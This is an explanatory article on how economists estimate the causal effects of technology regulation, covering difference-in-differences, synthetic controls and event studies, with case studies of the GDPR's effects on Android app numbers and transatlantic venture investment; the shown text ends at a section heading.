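# Measuring the causal effects of technology regulation on innovation and harm

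## How the effect of a law is measured

Technology regulation covers the rules governments set for new products and practices, such as chemicals, medical devices, the use of personal data and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Supporters of nearly every such rule predict fewer injuries, leaks or deaths, while critics predict fewer inventions and less investment. A few years later, ministers or legislators ask which side was right. Economists have developed several methods to answer this, and much of the argument over particular laws is about how well those methods fit the case.

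Comparing the years before a law with the years after it is usually a poor way to measure the law's effect, because other causes of change are counted too. In November 1988, California's voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking education. Cigarette sales fell afterward, but they had already been falling for years. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, put California's sales at 127 packs a person in 1975, 120 in 1980 and 90 in 1988, the last year before the law took effect. Attributing the whole later decline to Proposition 99 would credit the law with the effects of whatever was already reducing sales. A before-and-after comparison can also understate a law's effect. In a booming industry, investment may keep rising after a law that slows its growth, and the comparison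 would then miss the slowdown.

### Comparing two changes

To measure a law's effect, researchers compare what happened to the regulated group with what would have happened to it without the law. They can't observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. When two studies of the same law disagree, it is often because they estimated the counterfactual differently.

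If parliaments handed out laws by lottery, the estimate would be easy. They don't, so researchers look for a natural experiment: an event outside their control that exposes some units (firms, products, states, countries) and not others to a rule, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. The units that escaped the rule, or some of them, become the comparison group. The usual way to set the two groups side by side is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular research design of its kind. The formula is short:

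effect = (regulated group after − regulated group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

In an invented example, investors close 100 technology deals in the EU in the year before a law and 95 in the year after. In the United States, which has no such law, the count rises from 100 to 110. The estimated effect of the law is (95 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −15 deals. A before-and-after comparison of the EU alone would show a loss of 5. The other 10 come from assuming that, without the law, EU deals would also have risen to 110.

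*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) formally states the two assumptions this inference needs. The first, parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The second is that the law had no effect before it began. If both hold, the counterfactual equals the regulated group's starting level plus the comparison group's change. Subtracting the counterfactual from the observed outcome gives the formula above.

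The parallel trends assumption allows the two groups to differ in size or wealth, because any fixed gap between them cancels in the subtraction. But a shock that hits only one group at about the time of the law does not cancel. If there were a banking crisis only in Europe, for example, the estimate would wrongly attribute its effects to the law.

The parallel trends assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose Europe goes from 50 deals to 57 after a law takes effect there, while the United States goes from 100 to 110. If both would have grown by the same number of deals without the law, Europe would have reached 60, so the law reduced the count by 3. If both would have grown by the same percentage, Europe would have reached 55, so the law added 2. Roth and colleagues note that trends that are parallel in levels will generally not be parallel in logarithms, the scale economists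 use for percentage changes, and vice versa. When the two groups differ greatly in size, the choice of scale can determine whether the estimated effect is positive or negative, and the data will not always show which scale is right.

### Checking the earlier years

Researchers can't test the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the law. Instead, they plot the gap between the two groups each year and check whether it stays flat until the law's date and then changes.

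If two groups follow parallel trends before a law takes effect, that is weaker evidence than it seems that they would have stayed parallel without the law. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from the economists Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Boys have bar mitzvahs at 13, but the divergence is caused by something else that happens at the same age. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) makes the same point about pairs of countries, whose parallel movement before an event doesn't guarantee that they would have kept moving in parallel without it.

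Noise is the other problem. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists, and checks of earlier years often have low power. Roth and colleagues explain why this matters using the example of a law that has no effect and two groups that drift apart at a steady rate anyway. The groups drift as far apart in one period before the law as in one period after it, so if the data are equally noisy, the check on the earlier years and the test for an effect are equally likely to detect the drift. If the check detects it only half the time, the main test will report a false effect half the time, even though its stated error rate is 5%.

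Discarding the studies that fail the check does not solve this problem. In simulations for *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), the true effect was zero and the groups drifted apart by a tenth of a standard deviation per period. The test found an effect in 72% of all runs and in 25% of the runs that passed the check. Runs pass when noise happens to hide the drift, and the same noise then distorts the estimate for the years after the law.

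A better approach is to ask how badly parallel trends would have to fail before the result disappeared, which Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth have formalized. In the invented case, suppose the gap between Europe and America never changed by more than 5 deals in any earlier year. The estimate is −15, so, ignoring sampling error, the trends would have had to diverge by three times the largest earlier change to produce it if the law had no effect. That is probably reassuring in calm years, but if the law took effect at the start of a deep recession, a divergence that large might be quite ordinary.

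### Spillover and anticipation

If the law also affects the comparison group, the estimate is biased. This effect is called a spillover. In the earlier invented example, suppose that 5 of the 10 extra American deals were business that the law had displaced from Europe. Without the law, the United States would have reached 105 deals, so Europe's counterfactual is also 105 and the true effect on Europe is −10. The formula still gives −15, which overstates the effect by half. The world as a whole lost only 5 deals, so a politician who quotes −15 as the law's total harm to innovation overstates it by a factor of three.

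Spillovers can also hide an effect. A company that has rebuilt its systems for European customers may find it cheaper to use the same systems everywhere. If the law also lowers the number of American deals, say to 110 from the 115 they would have reached, the true effect on Europe is −20 but the formula still gives −15. Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, describes both channels for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was passed in April 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. The GDPR also binds foreign firms that target EU residents, so few places are unaffected by it. When many places adopt similar laws at different dates, the direction of the bias is much harder to determine, according to *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021).

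Timing raises a similar difficulty. Legislators usually pass a technology law well before it applies, so firms can respond before the legal start date. This early response, called anticipation, distorts the "before" figure. Suppose European deals stood at 104 when the law passed, 100 when it took effect and 85 afterwards, while American deals held at 100 throughout. The estimated effect is a fall of 15 deals if measured from the start date, but 19 if measured from passage. Abadie and colleagues recommend counting the "after" period from the first moment at which the outcome could react, though that moment can be hard to identify. An earlier date also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect the outcome.

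Firms may respond to a law after it takes effect as well as before. Johnson reports a survey in which most firms said they did not yet comply with the GDPR on the day it took effect. Most studies of the GDPR use 2018, when it took effect, and some also use 2016, when it was adopted. The right date depends on the outcome being studied. Firms probably started spending on lawyers in 2016, but consent banners could only put customers off once they appeared.

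### Few regulated places, and laws that arrive at different dates

Even an unbiased estimate needs a margin of error. A study of a technology law may cover a million firms, but they often sit in one regulated country. This causes a problem for the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. As *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) explains, the usual formula judges how much regulated places vary by chance by comparing them with each other. With only one regulated place, there is nothing to compare, so the formula puts its chance variation at zero and makes the estimate look far more precise than it is.

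In a simulation with 100 unregulated units and no true effect, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time with one regulated unit. The rate was 35% with two regulated units, 22% with three, and still 15% with five. More data from inside the same country does not help much, because a strike or an election there affects all its firms at once. The GDPR is therefore a smaller experiment than its coverage of some thirty countries suggests, because one decision put all of them under the rule on the same day.

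The remedies all rely on assumptions to estimate chance variation in the regulated place. A researcher can assume that it resembles chance variation in the unregulated places and measure it there. With a long enough record, the researcher can instead assume that the place's own past shows how much it normally varies. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may be wrong, but they advise against reporting results from the standard formula when only one group is under the rule.

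In the opposite case, staggered adoption, different units come under similar laws at different dates, as American states often do. For years, researchers put all the regulated units into a single two-way fixed effects regression, which removes each state's average level and each year's common movement, and took what was left as the law's effect. With two groups and two periods, this is exactly the difference-in-differences formula. But it can give badly wrong estimates when the dates are staggered, as the made-up example below shows. In every state in the example, the outcome would have stayed at 100 without a law.

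| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 2) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| State B (law from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The law lowers the outcome wherever it applies, by 10 in its first year and by 30 in its second, but the regression on these six numbers gives an effect of zero. It combines two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, it compares A with B, which has no law yet, and correctly gets −10. Between years 2 and 3, it compares B with A, which already has the law. B falls by 10, while A falls by 20 as the law's effect there grows from 10 to 30. B therefore seems to have gained 10, which cancels the −10 from the first comparison.

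The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression estimate is a weighted average of such pairs, including the second sort, which the literature calls forbidden comparisons. These cause no bias if a law's effect is the same everywhere and constant over time, but they can when effects build up slowly, as one would expect when firms take years to adapt. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed the standard fix. Their method takes each group of states that adopted in the same year and compares its change since the year before adoption only with that of states that have no law yet or never get one. It then averages the results with weights the researcher chooses openly. If the table includes a third state that never regulates and stays at 100, their method recovers the true average of about −17, while the old regression improves only to −10.

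*How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to re-run 1,430 staggered-adoption estimates from 116 economics papers. Switching to newer difference-in-differences methods changed the sign in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the method. Much of that is noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. The newer methods are also less precise, with standard errors 9% to 40% larger on average. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) repeated the exercise on 40 papers from business journals. Signs changed more often, in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons, mostly in data sets that firms enter and leave and in designs where every unit eventually adopts. Those comparisons come from around 30 papers, so one unusual paper can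 shift the figures. But studies of technology laws resemble Proserpio's sample more than Hull's, because they often follow start-ups or apps that come and go.

The newer methods still require correct adoption dates. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) proves that the old regression is biased when researchers misrecord adoption dates or when units act early, even if the law has the same effect everywhere.

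### Building a comparison group, and reading share prices

Sometimes no single place makes a good comparison. In 1988 people in the rest of the United States bought about 27% more cigarettes per head than Californians, and the two had been drifting apart since the late 1970s. Abadie and colleagues therefore used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unregulated units chosen to match the regulated unit's past. They first dropped the states that had brought in large tobacco programmes or big tax rises of their own, which left 38. A computer search then found the weights, none negative and all adding up to one, that best reproduced California's earlier sales and a few predictors such as cigarette prices and the share of young people. Only Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah received any weight. Synthetic California sold 91.6 packs a head in 1988, against 90.1 in the real one and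 114.2 in the average of the 38 states. By 2000 real sales were about 26 packs below the synthetic figure, and that gap is the estimated effect of the law. Unlike ordinary difference-in-differences, the method allows a hidden influence on smoking to grow or fade over time, so long as the mix shares California's exposure to it. A long and close match over earlier years is evidence that it does. Where the match is poor, Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method, and Abadie's *Using Synthetic Controls* (2020) adds that its validity depends on practical requirements that careless users skip. The policy must also not affect the places in the mix, according to the Urban Institute's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy* (2017).

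To judge whether a gap of 26 packs is large, researchers run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where the law can have had no effect. Abadie and colleagues treated each of the 38 comparison states as if it had passed the law in 1988, built a synthetic version of each, and compared the resulting gaps with California's. *Synthetic Control in Stata*, an online teaching tool, repeats the exercise and ranks California first. If the law had been assigned to a state at random, California would rank first by luck once in 39 times, or 2.6%. Laws are not passed at random, so this figure is only a rough guide. Researchers can also test a false start date. *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, a tutorial on the same data, uses 1985, and a gap that opened then would cast doubt on the result. The ranking test is standard for this method, but *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo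 Tests* (2024) notes that many of the best-known applications have few comparison units. With eleven comparison countries, the country that passed the law would rank first by luck one time in twelve.

A stock event study estimates a law's expected cost or benefit to firms from share price moves around a news date, so researchers don't have to wait years for a result. The researcher uses past data to work out how a firm's shares usually move with the market, and treats the difference on the day of the news as the effect. If a firm worth €50 billion normally moves one for one with the market, and its shares fall 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is −4%, or a loss of €2 billion. The method works only if the news is a surprise. If traders already thought the law 75% likely to pass, the price moves by only a quarter of the full expected effect when it passes, and nobody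 knows exactly what traders thought. Other news on the same day distorts the estimate, and start-ups have no share price to study. Above all, the result is a forecast of profits. Shares may fall because a law stops a firm from selling something dangerous, which costs shareholders money but may be the law's purpose.

### What counts as innovation, and what counts as harm

All these methods need an outcome to measure. Innovation and harm cannot be measured directly, so researchers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for each.

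The usual measures of innovation are patents, research and development (R&D) spending, venture funding and product launches. Patent records are long and detailed, but software firms often don't patent their work, and a raw count gives a trivial patent the same weight as a breakthrough. R&D spending measures what firms put into innovation, not what they produce. It can even rise because of a law, if firms record the salaries of engineers working on compliance as research. Start-ups seldom publish it. Venture funding is popular because it covers start-ups well and reacts quickly, but it reflects investors' expectations, and it crosses borders easily, which makes it especially prone to the spillover problem. Counts of new products are the closest to what customers see, but they give a flashlight app the same weight as a diagnostic tool, so a law that removes junk products will look the same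 as one that prevents good ones.

A law can change the direction of innovation as well as its amount. Johnson cites interviews in which start-ups and lawyers said that the GDPR had led some firms to drop products and had also created demand for encryption and compliance software. Counting new products cannot settle whether a compliance tool should be treated as a benefit of the law, which is a matter of judgement.

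Measures of harm have a worse problem, because the law itself often changes how people record harm. The GDPR, for example, requires firms to report data breaches. It should make breaches rarer, but it should also make firms notice and report more of them, so the published number could rise while the true number falls. Complaints are affected similarly, because a new law tells people that they may complain and gives them an office to write to. Injury counts depend on someone filling in a form, and a firm that expects an inspector may fill in more forms. The California study has a similar problem, since its cigarette figures come from tax receipts, which miss smuggled packs, and a tax rise gives people a reason to smuggle.

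Deaths are harder to hide or redefine than most other harms, but many products cause too few of them to give a study much statistical power. If a product kills about ten people a year, the annual count typically varies by about three through chance alone. A law that prevented three in ten of these deaths would be a success, but its effect could go undetected for years.

Data about ordinary business can have the same problem. Johnson describes a study of Adobe's web-traffic service, in which recorded site visits and sales fell by about 12% after the GDPR. Some of the drop certainly came from visitors who refused tracking but kept shopping, and some may be lost business. The study could only estimate a range for each share.

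### The law as written, as obeyed and as enforced

A study may measure the effect of a law as written, as firms obey it or as regulators enforce it. These are different treatments, just as a prescription differs from the pills a patient swallows. People argue about the text of a law, but firms respond to a mixture of the text, their lawyers' reading of it and the odds of being fined.

The GDPR shows how much a law's enforcement can differ from its text. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. By September 2022 a public tracker listed 1,279 fines, most of them €10,000 or less. Spain had issued 496 of them, and Luxembourg had the highest total, €746 million. Some websites had strong reasons to risk a fine. Johnson cites research in which advertising prices doubled when the advertiser could recognise the visitor by a cookie, a small identifying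 file in the browser. Several studies found that websites reduced their use of outside tracking and technology firms in May 2018 but returned to their old levels within months. Regulators fined nobody in that industry until the end of 2020.

A researcher who compares only the end points will find that the law had no effect on web tracking. That fairly describes the law as enforced in those years, but it doesn't show that the written rule would be harmless to websites, or useless to their visitors, if websites obeyed it. The same distinction matters when only some firms comply. If 40% of firms comply, the rest are unaffected, and average profits fall by 4%, then the firms that complied lost 10%. That 10% is the better estimate of the cost of full compliance if the other firms would have lost as much, which is doubtful because the firms with the most to lose have the strongest reason not to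 comply.

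## GDPR and the number of Android apps

Smartphone apps are useful for studying the GDPR's effect on new products because small firms and hobbyists launch hundreds of thousands of them, and many rely on personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the largest Android app store, from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the flow of new ones by 47.2%. They estimated that in the long run users would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, two computer scientists at Oxford, replied within weeks that the study had mostly measured the effect of Google's own clean-up of its store.

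Janßen and colleagues start from how the GDPR affects developers' costs and revenue. It obliges developers to get consent for many uses of personal data and to let users see and erase the data held about them, and it makes advertising based on that data less profitable. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and will withdraw it if that no longer justifies the cost of compliance, but has no reason to do so before the law applies. Someone planning a new app has to guess its earnings and pay the full cost of building it, so they will take the law into account in advance. Exits should therefore jump in May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, while launches should start falling earlier.

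Google does not publish a list of the apps in its store, so the team built one. They searched the store for each app on a partial list, added every "similar app" that Google suggested, and repeated this until they found only newly released apps. They then visited the store once a quarter and recorded which apps were available, how many ratings each had and which permissions it requested. They counted an app as gone after the last quarter in which they saw it.

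### The apps that left

Google Play grew from 2.1 million apps in July 2016 to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then shrank by almost a million by the end of 2018. An average of about 100,000 apps had left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. In the year around that quarter, 1.4 million apps left, about 1.1 million more than usual.

Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group but could not find one. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Taken at face value, this comparison puts the law's effect near zero. Janßen and colleagues attribute the similar rates to a spillover, since the GDPR binds any app with users in the EU. They may be right, but a cause unrelated to Europe would have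 produced the same figures.

They therefore rely on the kinds of apps that left as evidence. Of the apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the rest. The departing apps had few users (3.3% of the market in total), had received few updates and were less likely to offer in-app purchases. This pattern is consistent with a law that raises the cost of handling personal data, but also with Google removing neglected and abusive apps. *Caveats in Eliciting Mobile App Requirements* (2020) cites a study of 790,000 apps removed by Google, which found that most came from spamming developers.

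The timing of the decline fits the GDPR explanation less well in daily data. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) uses counts from AppBrain, a firm that tracks the store. On 29 March 2018 the total fell by 116,654 apps in one day. (The paper's text gives the year as 2019, but its chart shows 2018.) The total fell by another half million by the end of April, held steady until 19 May, and then fell by a further 750,000 by October. Roughly 45% of the decline therefore came before the law applied, which quarterly visits could not detect. Some developers probably left early, but a single decision at Google seems a much more likely cause of the one-day drop than separate decisions by the apps' owners, unless AppBrain changed how it counted apps.

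Kollnig and Binns also cite Apple's store, where the number of apps stayed flat between the first and second quarters of 2018 and then fell from 2.03 to 1.96 million. This evidence is useful, but Apple is an awkward comparison group because it had begun its own clean-up earlier. MacRumors (2018) reported that Apple told developers in September 2016 that it would remove outdated apps, and that it later cracked down on clones and spam. Apple also charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once, so abandoned apps accumulate on Google Play. By 2018, Apple's store may have held fewer of the marginal apps that a new compliance cost would drive out.

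Janßen and colleagues considered whether Google's policies explained the spike and thought the timing did not fit. Google had given developers until 15 March 2017, more than a year before the GDPR applied, to add a valid privacy policy or risk removal, and it tightened its review of new apps in late 2019, more than a year after. Kollnig and Binns reply that the 2017 purge barely reduced the number of apps in the store that year, so Google probably carried it out in 2018. They also blame a rule, announced in December 2017, that required apps to target a recent version of Android, and say that Google removed apps whose owners had not updated them. They are wrong about this, because Google's announcement (Google, 2017) stated that existing apps without updates "are unaffected", and the rule did not apply to new apps until August 2018.

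Stronger evidence for the critics comes from *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2018* (Ahn, 2019), a post by a Google Play manager, which reports that Google suspended over 66% more apps in 2018 than in the year before. Janßen and colleagues quote Google's figure of more than 700,000 takedowns in 2017. If both figures count the same thing, Google removed over 1.1 million apps in 2018, an increase of about 460,000. That increase would account for less than half of the 1.1 million extra exits, and perhaps much less, because many of the apps Google removes probably disappear before a quarterly visit can record them. These figures leave room for a large GDPR effect, but they also show that Google policed apps unusually heavily in the year of the spike, which the study leaves out.

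The team's survey suggests a smaller effect on exits. In October 2019 they collected about 650 usable answers from German app developers. About 85% complained of administrative burdens, 48% of extra costs and 36% of not knowing the regulation's details. According to the main text, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, a figure repeated in *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary by NBER, which issued the paper. According to the paper's appendix, however, those 13.7% had removed an app temporarily, and only 6.5% had deleted one permanently. Developers who had given up were unlikely to answer, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be much higher to account for the loss of a third of the store.

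The GDPR surely pushed out some apps, but "a third" is better understood as an upper limit than as an estimate. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, nevertheless reported it as the share of apps "forced to exit". Joel Waldfogel, one of the paper's four authors, played the figure down in a Technology Policy Institute podcast, *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022). He acknowledged that Google had done some cleaning up of its own, and called the exits unimportant because hardly anyone used the apps. He thought the real harm was the loss of new app launches.

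### The apps that never arrived

Launches are harder to count than exits. The team detected only 44% of apps in the quarter they launched and another 26% in the quarter after, so the newest cohorts always look too small. To correct for this, they compared cohorts at equal ages. Their regression estimates the difference in the logarithm of the number of apps launched per quarter between cohorts born before and after the GDPR, controlling for age. The coefficient is −0.639, and since e^(−0.639) is 0.528, launches fell by 47.2%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

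The 47.2% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, so it includes the effect of anything else that discouraged launches from mid-2018 onward. The paper's main and best defence is that launches also halved on Apple's store by late 2018, which Google's policing can't explain. The Oxford reply compares the total number of apps on the two stores and doesn't address this point.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because launches on Apple's store were already falling. Appfigures' *iOS Developers Ship 29% Fewer Apps In 2017, The First Ever Decline* reports that developers released 755,000 new iPhone apps in 2017, down 29%, while Android releases rose about 17% to more than 1.5 million. Developers anticipating the GDPR could in principle explain an early fall, but they would have had to anticipate it on iPhones and not on Android. Apple's new limits on apps made from commercial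 templates are a likelier cause of at least part of the fall. On Google's side, Ahn reported that rejected submissions, which are apps that didn't launch, rose by more than 55% in 2018. It is quite possible that Apple and Google tightened their rules a year or so apart and produced what looks like one common decline.

One result does favour the GDPR explanation. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0%, whereas a filter against junk should barely affect apps that many people want. Kollnig and Binns mention that Google also changed its search algorithm in 2018 and that some developers saw their downloads drop suddenly, which could explain some of the fall but probably not all of it. In the survey, 8.6% of developers said they had held back a finished app because of the GDPR, and that figure excludes apps that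 were never started.

App launches clearly fell. AppBrain's separate count also shows a drop from about 200,000 a quarter to about 100,000, and then to 60,000 in 2020. The GDPR probably caused part of the fall, but nothing published so far shows how much. A revised paper that modelled Google's removals and rejections might have narrowed the range, but in early 2026 the economics catalogue IDEAS listed only the May 2022 working paper by Janßen and colleagues, and co-author Kesler's website listed no journal version.

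### From fewer launches to lost value

The welfare estimate depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they could predict this perfectly, higher costs would stop only unsuccessful apps, and users would lose little. If they could not predict it at all, halving launches would also halve the number of successful apps. Janßen and colleagues tested this by comparing the 47.2% fall in launches with the fall in use of the post-GDPR cohorts, with new ratings as a proxy for use. As a share of all Android users, use of these cohorts fell by 45.3%, almost as much as launches did. Their main estimate therefore treats success as completely unpredictable.

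They then built a structural model, which is a set of equations describing how people choose, with parameters estimated from data, that allows researchers to simulate a situation nobody has observed. In each quarter a user picks an app or picks nothing. Each app has an average appeal, δ, and each user adds some personal taste. A parameter σ measures how easily one app replaces another. At σ = 1 apps are perfect substitutes and losing some costs users nothing. The team estimated σ at 0.36. Consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, is then

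CS = (M/α) × ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

where M is the number of Android users, α is their sensitivity to price and the sum runs over all apps. Deleting apps at random shrinks the sum in proportion. As a rough approximation, surplus therefore moves with the number of apps raised to the power 1−σ. With 52.8% of apps left, 0.528^0.64 is about 0.66, a loss of a third. The full simulation took the store as it stood in the second quarter of 2017, deleted 47.2% of its apps at random, repeated this 500 times and arrived at a loss of 31.9%.

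The calculation assumes that the GDPR caused the whole fall in launches, that the fall is permanent, and that the surviving apps stay as they were, with no gain to users from better privacy. The full loss would occur only once every app from before the law had gone, which would take years, since one app in ten in the data was about four years old or more. The team estimated σ from how apps' market shares moved as the number of apps changed. If Google was removing mainly the worst apps, the average share of the rest would rise only because the mix had changed, and the estimate of σ would be wrong.

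Some of the paper's own variations on the model give much smaller losses. With σ at 0.75, the loss is 13%. When developers have enough foresight to match the slightly smaller fall in successful apps, it is 17.5%. That takes a correlation of only 0.12 between predicted and actual quality, so the 32% estimate depends heavily on developers having no foresight. Both variations still assume that the GDPR caused every missing launch. If it caused half of them, the approximation above gives a loss of about 16% even with no foresight. The model explains well why losing launches whose success is unpredictable does harm that a simple count of apps doesn't capture, but 32% is near the top of the range that the paper's evidence supports.

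The dollar estimates are weaker still. The paper puts the loss at $28.74 per user a year and the gain from fewer intrusive permissions at between $1.13 and $11.25. The loss depends on α, which the paper acknowledges it cannot estimate convincingly. It also calculates that if the true surplus were below 28% of its estimate, the store would have had too many apps before the GDPR, and some reduction would have been a gain. The paper stops short of judging the law on these numbers.

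### When the platform changes its rules too

Other studies of app regulation can face the same problem, because Google and Apple set rules for every developer on their stores and can change them in the same month that a law changes. The two changes may also be connected. If Google policed its store more strictly because of concerns about the GDPR, the removals are part of the law's effect, but if it would have done so anyway, they belong in the counterfactual. In the post, Ahn gives harmful apps as the reason and doesn't mention the GDPR, but this is only weak evidence that the law played no part.

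A later episode shows how such a coincidence can mislead. The news site TechSpot reported that Google Play shrank from 3.4 million apps in early 2024 to 1.8 million about a year later, a fall of 47%, after Google raised its quality standards in July 2024. At about the same time, the EU was requiring developers to publish their names and addresses. IBTimes UK's *Google Play Slashes 1.6 Million Apps In Brutal Crackdown On Low-Quality Content* pointed out that Apple enforced the same EU requirement and lost no apps. Someone who saw only Google's counts could have attributed the fall, which was larger than the one in 2018, to the EU rule. New releases on Google Play still rose by 7.1% in early 2025, so a purge does not necessarily reduce launches.

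The problem largely disappears when only one platform changes a rule. In *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, Kesler compared more than 580,000 Apple apps, before and after Apple required apps to ask permission to track people, with apps on Google's store, where the requirement didn't apply. He found small short-run effects on how apps make money. The trade site PPC Land reported that his July 2026 update, with four years of data, still found no shift from advertising to payments.

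Kollnig and Shadbolt argue in *How Decisions by Apple and Google obstruct App Privacy* that the GDPR's effect on apps can be properly assessed only with Google's own data on removals. With a dated log that separated Google's removals from developers' withdrawals, researchers could recount exits without the apps Google purged. A log of rejected submissions would similarly help them account for Google's role in the number of launches. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires Google's and Apple's app stores to give approved researchers access to data for studying "systemic risks", but it is unclear whether the negative effects of a privacy law would qualify.

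## GDPR, venture investment and firms' use of data

Janßen and colleagues used a before-and-after comparison because they could not find app developers unaffected by the GDPR. Johnson's review of the economic research on the law lists the lack of a clean comparison group as the first of three obstacles. The GDPR took effect in all EU countries on the same day, so none of them can serve as the comparison. The second obstacle is that compliance and enforcement vary by country, industry, firm size and year. The third is that the law removes some of the data researchers need. People who refuse tracking disappear from the records, their exact number is unknown, and they differ from the people who remain.

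How much each obstacle matters depends on what a study measures. Studies of venture investment can still observe deals under GDPR, because deals are not personal data, but spillovers into the comparison group are a serious risk. Website studies can date a change to within days of the law taking effect, but they miss some visitors.

### Venture deals in Europe and the United States

Venture capital is money that investors put into young firms in return for part ownership. The first estimate of the GDPR's effect on it came out six months after the law began to apply. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared 24 EU countries with the American states, using 21,726 deals made between July 2017 and September 2018 from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups. Relative to America, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the average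 amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

These results depend heavily on method. The estimated fall in deals was 9.1% when the team used a regression on the logarithm of deals instead of a model built for counts. The estimated weekly loss of investment for each country in each of two broad industry groups fell from $13.9 million to $3.4 million when the team capped the largest totals. A few giant funding rounds evidently had a lot of influence on the larger figure.

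ITIF (2018) said the study showed that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent". That figure probably comes from combining the two main estimates, since 0.824 × 0.604 is 0.498. But in the study's own regression on total money raised, the estimated gap was 26.5%, and this was a gap relative to America, not an absolute fall. In their critical review *Innovation and the GDPR* (February 2026), Martin and von Grafenstein note that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021.

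*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2021, covers January 2014 to April 2019 and adds a second database, VentureXpert. The publisher's summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021), reports that monthly deals in Europe fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The gap was about 31% for ventures that rely more on data and 30.3% for ventures up to three years old. The article's abstract reports much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start date, so investors do not seem to have anticipated it much. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) also found that first funding rounds fell by 17.8%, and by more for ventures selling to consumers (22.7%) than for those selling to businesses (12.4%).

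A follow-up with the economist Mario Leccese asked which investors had pulled back. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, used 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 and counted them by month in each of the 24 European countries, the 50 American states and Washington, D.C. In simplified form, their model is

expected deals = exp(place effect + month effect + β × [in the EU and after May 2018] + local economic conditions)

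with a separate term for the two years between adoption and the start date. For deals led by an investor from the other side of the Atlantic, β is −0.231. Since e^(−0.231) is 0.794, deals that Americans led in Europe fell by 20.6%, and the money in them fell by 13.2%. The corresponding falls for deals that Europeans led in Europe were 13.0% and 4.5%, and the evidence for them was statistically weaker. The team's explanation is that Americans knew less about how European regulators would read the law, so checking a European start-up became more expensive for them.

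The comparison group for the 20.6% figure is deals that European investors led in America, so anything that moved European investors' money to America would also widen the gap.

The differences between types of venture are consistent with the effect of a privacy law, but the evidence is weaker than the summaries suggest. American-led deals fell by 24.8% for ventures with keywords such as "data", "apps" or "AI", and by 14.5% for the rest. They fell by 23.4% for ventures that had never raised money before and by 16.1% for follow-on deals. Treating the estimates as independent, each difference is only about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced either. The 14.5% fall among ventures that rely less on data could mean that the GDPR deterred investors from European ventures in general, or that something else did.

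Two other numbers from the paper have been widely repeated. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a digest of the paper, puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year. This is 10% of the $55 million that an average European country received each month in deals with an American participant, multiplied by 24 countries and 12 months. The 10% estimate is only weakly significant. The digest also repeats that the share of European deals with both American and European investors rose by 37 percentage points. That can't be right, because the estimate comes from a probit, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, and its coefficient of 0.206 can shift a probability by at most about 8 points.

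The GDPR's effect on American participation in European venture deals shrank with time. Participation was up to 26% lower in the first ten months after the law took effect and about 15% lower by the end of 2019. The pandemic makes data from later years hard to use.

### An American boom, or money that moved

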